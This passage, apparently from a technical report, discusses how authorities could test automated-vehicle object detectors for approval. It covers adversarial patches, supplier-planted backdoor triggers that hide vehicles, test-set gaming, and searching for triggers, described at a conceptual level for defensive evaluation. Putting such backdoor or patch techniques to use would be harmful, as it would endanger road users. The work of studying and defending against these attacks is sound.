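ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, fills much of this gap. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks among the standards they compare. It counts robustness, the ability to generalise to new situations, reliability, predictability and bias among a model's safety-related properties. It recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. A manufacturer that follows it should have evidence about its detector's robustness that could go into a safety case.

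If that evidence comes from tests with random noise, it is weak evidence of resistance to attack, so an assessor would need to check whether the testers had searched for the worst case and how hard they had tried. The specification also seems to add little on model inversion or theft, since Pavlitska and colleagues don't list confidentiality among the model properties they take from it. Another standard, ANSI/UL 4600, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem for automated vehicles and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

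### When the supplier is the threat

An assessment of roadside attackers doesn't cover risks from the companies that build the detector. In a report dated 30 January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group assessed 107 risks from connected and automated vehicles and ranked 14 as top risks. Several of these concern suppliers that a government or military could pressure into adding hidden software or hardware, or into changing how an ADS behaves. Such a supplier may already have direct access to the vehicle, which bypasses many of the controls that type approval requires, and can deliver the change in an ordinary update. The group concludes that type approval was created mainly for traffic safety and doesn't sufficiently mitigate these risks.

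Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to identify and manage risks from their suppliers. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment requires safety-management arrangements with any organisation that helps to develop, build or deploy an ADS. These provisions work well for careless suppliers, which will usually cooperate once someone points out a problem, but a malicious supplier can sign the contract, pass the audit and still do what its government demands.

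Sabotage by a supplier is harder to catch in a detector than in ordinary code, because the detector's behaviour depends on millions of weights that nobody can check by reading them. A supplier could train the detector to ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern on it. The detector would score normally on every test image without the pattern, and the secure update process would deliver it with the flaw intact. A supplier might also leave the detector unchanged and use its weights to design adversarial patches against the approved version.

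The NIS Cooperation Group recommends measures to reduce the EU's dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for the systems that process sensor data and make decisions. It also wants member states to be able to exclude such suppliers from critical supply chains. Its report is advisory and does not change any approval rule. An excluded supplier could no longer send updates, but it would still have its copy of the detector's weights. Adversarial patches designed with those weights could work until the manufacturer replaced the detector in every car.

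## Testing a detector for approval when someone may attack it

If a car passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a true rate of 0.1%, the probability of 3,000 passes in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. The calculation assumes that conditions on the road follow the same distribution as those in the tests. That can be roughly true of weather and traffic, but an attacker can choose conditions that make the detector fail.

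Suppose a car will meet 10,000 equally likely street scenes, and its detector misses the pedestrian in one of them. Three thousand random tests have only a 26% chance of including that scene, so the car will probably pass. A failure rate of 0.01% might be acceptable for accidental failures, but an attacker who finds the scene can recreate it at will. If none of the 10,000 scenes contains an adversarial poster, tests drawn from them provide no evidence about posters, however many are run.

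Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, propose simulating the attacker, because random changes to images underestimate someone who uses optimisation. For each test image, the evaluator runs every attack that the assumed attacker could afford and keeps the smallest change that succeeds. The probability of damage is then

P(damage) = P(attack succeeds) × P(nobody notices, given success).

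If attacks succeed on 40% of images and people would notice 70% of those, then attacks succeed unnoticed on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of images. Running every attack on every image matters because different attacks work on different images. If two attacks each succeed on 60% of images and their successes are independent, at least one would succeed on 84%.

This estimate assumes an attack, so it doesn't measure how often attacks will happen. Its second factor is also hard to apply to cars. Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that people are less likely to notice smaller changes, but a large poster can hang in plain view without anyone recognising it as an attack.

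### What a test has to specify

An evaluator must make at least six choices before a pass or fail is meaningful, and earlier research shows how much each can matter.

| Choice | Effect on the result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the detector | DINO lost at most 40% of its mAP to attacks designed on other models, and 97% to attacks that used its own gradients | Winter and colleagues; Jayasundara and colleagues |
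| Budget | Attacks that hide objects cut SSD's mAP to 32.7 at an L2 budget of 1.0, and to 1.6 at 3.0 | Lébé and colleagues |
| Aim | At the same budget, FCOS scored 66.7 when the attack changed classes and 36.9 when it shifted boxes | Lébé and colleagues |
| Adaptation to the defence | A smooth patch hid stop signs 37.5% of the time with no defence and 48.3% against Jedi | Wu and colleagues |
| Physical conditions | A false stop sign fooled YOLOv5 in 85.4% of frames in sun and 47.8% at night | Ma and colleagues |
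| Pass criterion | Attacks hid a stop sign in about 45% of frames, but no simulated car ran it | Wang and colleagues |

Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend white-box tests, in which the tester has full access to the model, so that an audit covers the worst case. They also recommend testing both targeted attacks, which are meant to produce a particular wrong answer, and untargeted ones. They found no scientific consensus on how to measure the size of a change to the input for automated cars, so an evaluator has to choose a measure and justify it.

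The budget should also cover the evaluator's effort. A team that stops after an afternoon will find fewer weaknesses than one that works for a month, and both could report that their attacks failed. France's first-level security certification for IT products allows a fixed 25 days of expert testing.

Even with all six choices made, an attack can fail because the evaluator ran it badly. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend checking that a larger budget raises the attack's success rate and that a very large one reduces the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. If either check fails, a good score is probably due to a weak attack.

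### What the existing proposals have tested

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few trials of audit requirements for AI in vehicles. The researchers, from the car-parts supplier ZF, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, proposed 50 requirements and tried three of them on a classifier that names cropped German traffic signs. One of the three limits how far performance may fall in the worst case. With a pass mark of 90% accuracy, the classifier failed in simulated heavy rain (about 79%) and under a digital PGD attack (about 21%).

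The rain and the 90% mark are examples, and the real values are left to experts on each system. The attack result is also hard to interpret without a precise budget, which is given only as 0.3. If each colour value could change by 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, that is 76 brightness levels, which should reduce an undefended classifier to guessing, with about 2% accuracy for 43 kinds of sign. If 0.3 was an L2 limit, the average change is only about 1.4 levels per value in a 32-by-32-pixel picture. The score of 21% would fit a small budget or a poorly optimised attack, so a manufacturer and an authority could easily disagree about what such a result means.

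Physical attacks are harder to standardise. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for designing patches that make a classifier misread traffic signs. GRAPHITE's inventors reported that the patches worked in 77.5% of simulated views. The reproduction reached 75.4% with the same kinds of view, but only 55.0% with different ones. In another digital test, a change of perspective reduced the success rate from 70% to 23%. When Hamon and Junklewitz stuck paper prints on a real stop sign in a laboratory, a small change in the camera's angle could decide whether the attack worked.

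One study, which tested a single attack on a single classifier, concludes that sticker attacks on real roads require significant resources and knowledge. A manufacturer could cite this to rate the feasibility of such an attack as low, but later researchers have fooled detectors from moving cars. For a technical service, the more useful lesson may be that copying a published attack is difficult. A laboratory whose patch fails can't tell whether the detector is strong or the patch is poor unless it shows that the patch works on a detector known to be vulnerable.

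PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, studied how to assess automated vehicles that use AI. Its threat survey, *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems* by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues, included adversarial examples. Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues then designed a certification scheme in *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. An evaluator would survey published attacks on similar AI components and do a minimal check of whether they could be exploited, within the resource limits of the French first-level certification.

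Attacks on AI can take a lot of work, so under the scheme, the developer argues which ones could apply. That saves time, but the developer has an interest in arguing that few do. Bannour and colleagues also raise the more basic problem that engineers rarely write down exactly what a neural network should recognise, so it can be unclear whether a missed pedestrian in a blurred image is a vulnerability or an ordinary limitation. They propose using descriptions of driving scenarios as an indirect specification.

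The attack tests in this scheme seem to have remained a proposal, although other parts of PRISSMA ran tests. *Réalisation de la deuxième campagne d'essais d'évaluation en environnement contrôlé*, by Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues, lists robustness and overfitting tests among those on closed sites, and Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues describe trials of simulation for approval. But the security tests that Chopinet, Deniau and colleagues report covered communication equipment and did not directly target AI components. Bannour and colleagues' scheme would also operate alongside type approval, not as part of it.

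Fernández Llorca and colleagues based their audit plan on a workshop with 21 experts and ran no tests. The plan covers the model's design, its robustness within the larger system and the soundness of any defences.

### A pass mark for the detector or for the whole car

Testing the detector alone is quick and repeatable. At the 0.37 seconds per image that Chow and colleagues needed for their vanishing attack, an evaluator can attack 5,000 images in about half an hour. The result doesn't depend on the weather or on whether a lidar caught the error, and it shows which component needs repair. The test is also useful to a supplier that sells one detector to several carmakers.

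Choosing the pass mark is difficult because white-box attacks with a budget of 8 levels reduce most undefended detectors to an mAP close to zero. A demanding pass mark would fail nearly all of them, including some in cars that would still stop safely, but one low enough for them to pass would guarantee almost nothing.

A pass mark for the whole car is easier to justify than one for the detector because it depends on whether the car avoids harm. The car must stop for the pedestrian, whichever component makes that possible. Such a test also gives the manufacturer credit for tracking, maps and extra sensors, and reveals attacks on planning that a detector test would miss.

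But whole-car tests are slow. An evaluator needs 59 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate in one set of conditions is below 5%. Three speeds, three kinds of lighting and two attack aims make 18 sets of conditions, which require 1,062 runs. At ten minutes each, the runs would take 177 hours on a test track for a single pattern. Simulation would help, although the simulated stop-sign tests showed that the outcome can depend on how hard the car brakes.

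The two kinds of test work best together. The evaluator can use the detector to search for the most harmful patterns and then test the worst of them on the car. Only the result on the car determines whether the vehicle type passes. Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention a different order, in which evaluators test the whole system first and examine components only if it fails. That order has a serious drawback for attacks, because an evaluator who hasn't studied the detector has no strong pattern to test on the car.

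A pass for the whole car should also apply only to cars with the same equipment as the one tested. If the car stopped only because its lidar detected the pedestrian, a version without lidar would need its own test.

### Giving a laboratory the weights

A technical service that has the weights can test the detector much harder, but the weights could then leak from there too. If five organisations hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 4.9%. A laboratory that tests detectors for many manufacturers would be an especially attractive target. A legal duty of confidentiality discourages its staff from disclosing the weights but doesn't prevent theft.

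The manufacturer could instead keep the weights on its own server, accept images from the laboratory and return the gradients. The laboratory would then have to verify that the server runs the same detector as the car, for instance by comparing their outputs on identical images. Small differences are likely, because engineers often compress a network before installing it. This arrangement keeps the weights private, but it shows the manufacturer every test image.

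A third option is for the laboratory's staff to bring their own software to an isolated computer on the manufacturer's premises. After the test, both sides watch as the computer's storage is wiped. This is less convenient, but neither side keeps the other's secrets. It is probably the best choice for a detector used in a large fleet.

An authority can set conditions for the places that hold the weights, whichever option it prefers. Bannour and colleagues propose auditing the sites where developers build AI models, to check for specific protections against extraction and poisoned training data. They also propose renewing the qualification of specialist evaluators every two years. Similar site audits could cover a laboratory's own computers.

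### Test sets that manufacturers can train on

A manufacturer that has the test images can train on them and score well without making the detector any better on the road. One requirement Alagarswamy and colleagues tried was that training and test data be independent. To check it, they read the documentation and code and found that the classifier's developers had split the data before training. This kind of check can catch honest mistakes, such as putting frames from one video in both sets, but a cheating manufacturer could leave the extra training out of the documents.

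An authority can use membership inference to check whether a manufacturer trained its detector on the test images. The method is unreliable for a single image but more informative across a whole test set. Suppose the authority publishes 1,000 test images and keeps another 1,000, made in the same way, secret. An attack that is right 71% of the time, like the one Park and Kang ran on SSD, would flag about 290 images in each set if the manufacturer trained on neither. If the manufacturer trained on the whole published set, the attack would flag about 710 of those images and still only 290 of the secret ones. If it trained on just 100 published images, the attack would flag about 332 of the published set. That difference of 42 is only about twice what chance would typically produce, so it would justify investigating the manufacturer but not accusing it.

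Without the secret half, the authority could mistake an easy test set for a stolen one, because a detector can respond to easy images as if it had been trained on them. There seems to be no published trial of this check in vehicle approval, and it would miss a manufacturer that photographed the same test dummies itself and trained on those pictures. Comparing the detector's accuracy on the two halves is simpler, and a clearly better score on the published half would be a reason to rely only on the secret one.

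Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend keeping audit tests secret. But secrecy makes a result harder to challenge, and physical tests may not stay secret, because the car's own cameras record every poster on the track and the manufacturer may be able to download the recordings.

Attack tests can avoid much of this problem. An authority can publish the rules, including the attack's budget, aims and range of distances, and have the evaluator compute new patterns for each detector once the test begins. Manufacturers can use the rules to prepare, but they can't train a detector on the test patterns in advance.

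### Inversion as an inspection tool

An evaluator who has the weights could also use model inversion to look for flaws in what the detector learned. If reconstructed pedestrians always appeared on zebra crossings, as DIODE's trains appeared on tracks, the evaluator could check whether the detector misses people elsewhere. If wheelchair users had their own class, estimates of class frequencies from the detector's biases might suggest that its training data included very few of them.

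These methods can suggest tests but can't replace them, because an evaluator might see meaning in a reconstructed image that isn't there. Explanations of individual decisions can't replace tests either. Alagarswamy and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, on 60 images of each kind of sign. The highlighted areas were mostly in the centre, where the sign is, so the classifier passed this requirement, even though an attack in the same trial cut accuracy to 21%.

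Hidden triggers, such as a mark that makes a sabotaged detector ignore any vehicle carrying it, are harder to find by inversion. Ordinary inversion would probably not reveal the mark, because the batch normalisation statistics that guide DIODE are averages over all the training images. If a feature has a mean of 0.80 on normal images and 1.80 on the one image in a thousand that shows the mark, the stored mean rises only to 0.801. DIODE also searches for images in which the detector finds objects, whereas this mark makes the detector miss them.

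An evaluator can search for a trigger directly by looking for the smallest pattern that produces the suspected behaviour on many images:

minimise over *p* and *m*: average of *L*(*f*(*x* with *p* in area *m*), *y*\*) + *c* · |*m*|.

Here *p* is the pattern, |*m*| is the size of the area it covers, *y*\* is the list of boxes with the vehicles removed, and *c* sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the area small. If hiding cyclists or signs takes about 900 pixels but hiding vehicles takes only 40, the difference is suspicious.

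If a search for hidden triggers finds a small patch that makes the detector miss vehicles, that doesn't prove sabotage, because honestly trained detectors are also vulnerable to small adversarial patches. The search can also miss a trigger that covers a large area, needs two marks at once or depends on an ordinary object. Fernández Llorca and colleagues call detecting such triggers an open research problem and recommend using several methods with different assumptions. For approval, a car should fail the test if a small mark reliably hides vehicles from its detector and the car then fails to brake, whether or not someone planted the weakness.

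### After an update or a new attack

Bannour and colleagues would limit a certificate to the exact version tested, so changing a single byte of code would require at least a new assessment. To keep this affordable, the developer would describe the changes, and the evaluator would repeat only the tests they affect. This works well when an update changes one part of a program, but retraining can change every weight in a detector, which makes it hard to tell which earlier results still hold.

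Repeating every test after each update isn't realistic either, because monthly updates would turn the 1,062 track runs from the earlier example into 12,744 a year. A manufacturer could instead run the automated detector tests on every update and repeat the track tests only if the results worsen by more than an agreed margin, or if the sensors, tracker or planner change. It would have to compute new attacks for each update, because patterns designed for the old weights may fail on the new ones even if the detector is just as vulnerable.

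A newly published attack leaves the car unchanged but makes the evidence behind its approval out of date. An authority has three main responses.

| Response | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | Shows whether the attack works on this car | Takes time, and a failed copy of the attack can look like a safe car |
| Monitoring | Can reveal unexplained failures in the fleet and new attacks in the literature | Misses attacks that leave no record |
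| Withdrawal | Stops further sales of the type | Doesn't repair cars already on the road |

Monitoring should be continuous because it is the cheapest and helps the authority decide when to retest. In Bannour and colleagues' scheme, a certificate lasts five years, and the developer reports newly discovered vulnerabilities every month. If one proves exploitable, the product needs a new certificate. If the product is unchanged after five years and an evaluator finds no vulnerability, the certificate is extended by two years. If the product fails this check, the operator may get two months to replace it.

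Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend repeating audits after significant updates or advances in attack techniques. In the EU, authorities can also retest cars already on the market. But a published attack on a public detector shouldn't be enough to withdraw an approval, since most such attacks have failed on production cars. Withdrawal makes more sense if an evaluator has reproduced the attack on the approved vehicle type, the car behaved dangerously, and the manufacturer missed a deadline for fixing the problem. If the danger is immediate, the authority could first restrict the automated function, for example to daylight or low speeds.

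### The objection that tests reward defences against known attacks

Attack tests may make cars better at passing attack tests and little else, because manufacturers could train their detectors on the patches in the test while attackers use different ones. Good evidence supports this concern. For example, training on patched stop signs gave Wu and colleagues' detector no protection against patches on people. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also warn that developers often optimise models to pass audits, and that the small number of attacks in public software libraries makes this easier.

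This argument is strong against a fixed list of patches but weaker against a test in which the evaluator has the weights, knows the defences and designs a new attack for each detector. A manufacturer can prepare for such a test only by making the detector harder to attack in general or making the car less dependent on it. The authority can also keep some types of attack secret and compare the detector's results on those with its results on the published types. If it resists the published types but fails against the secret ones, its developers have probably trained it for the test.

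A certified defence would fully answer the objection that tests can't include every attack, but only within narrow limits, and current certified defences cover few of the objects that matter. Redundancy is more practical. A car that also uses lidar can still detect a pedestrian when an unfamiliar printed pattern fools the camera, although an attacker may target both sensors.

Even a skilled evaluator can miss an attack that someone else later finds, so a pass is always weaker evidence than a fail. A certificate could make this clear by stating who searched for attacks, what access they had and how long they spent. For example, it could state that three specialists with access to the detector's weights searched for 25 days, and that none of their patterns made the car fail to brake at speeds up to 50 km/h.
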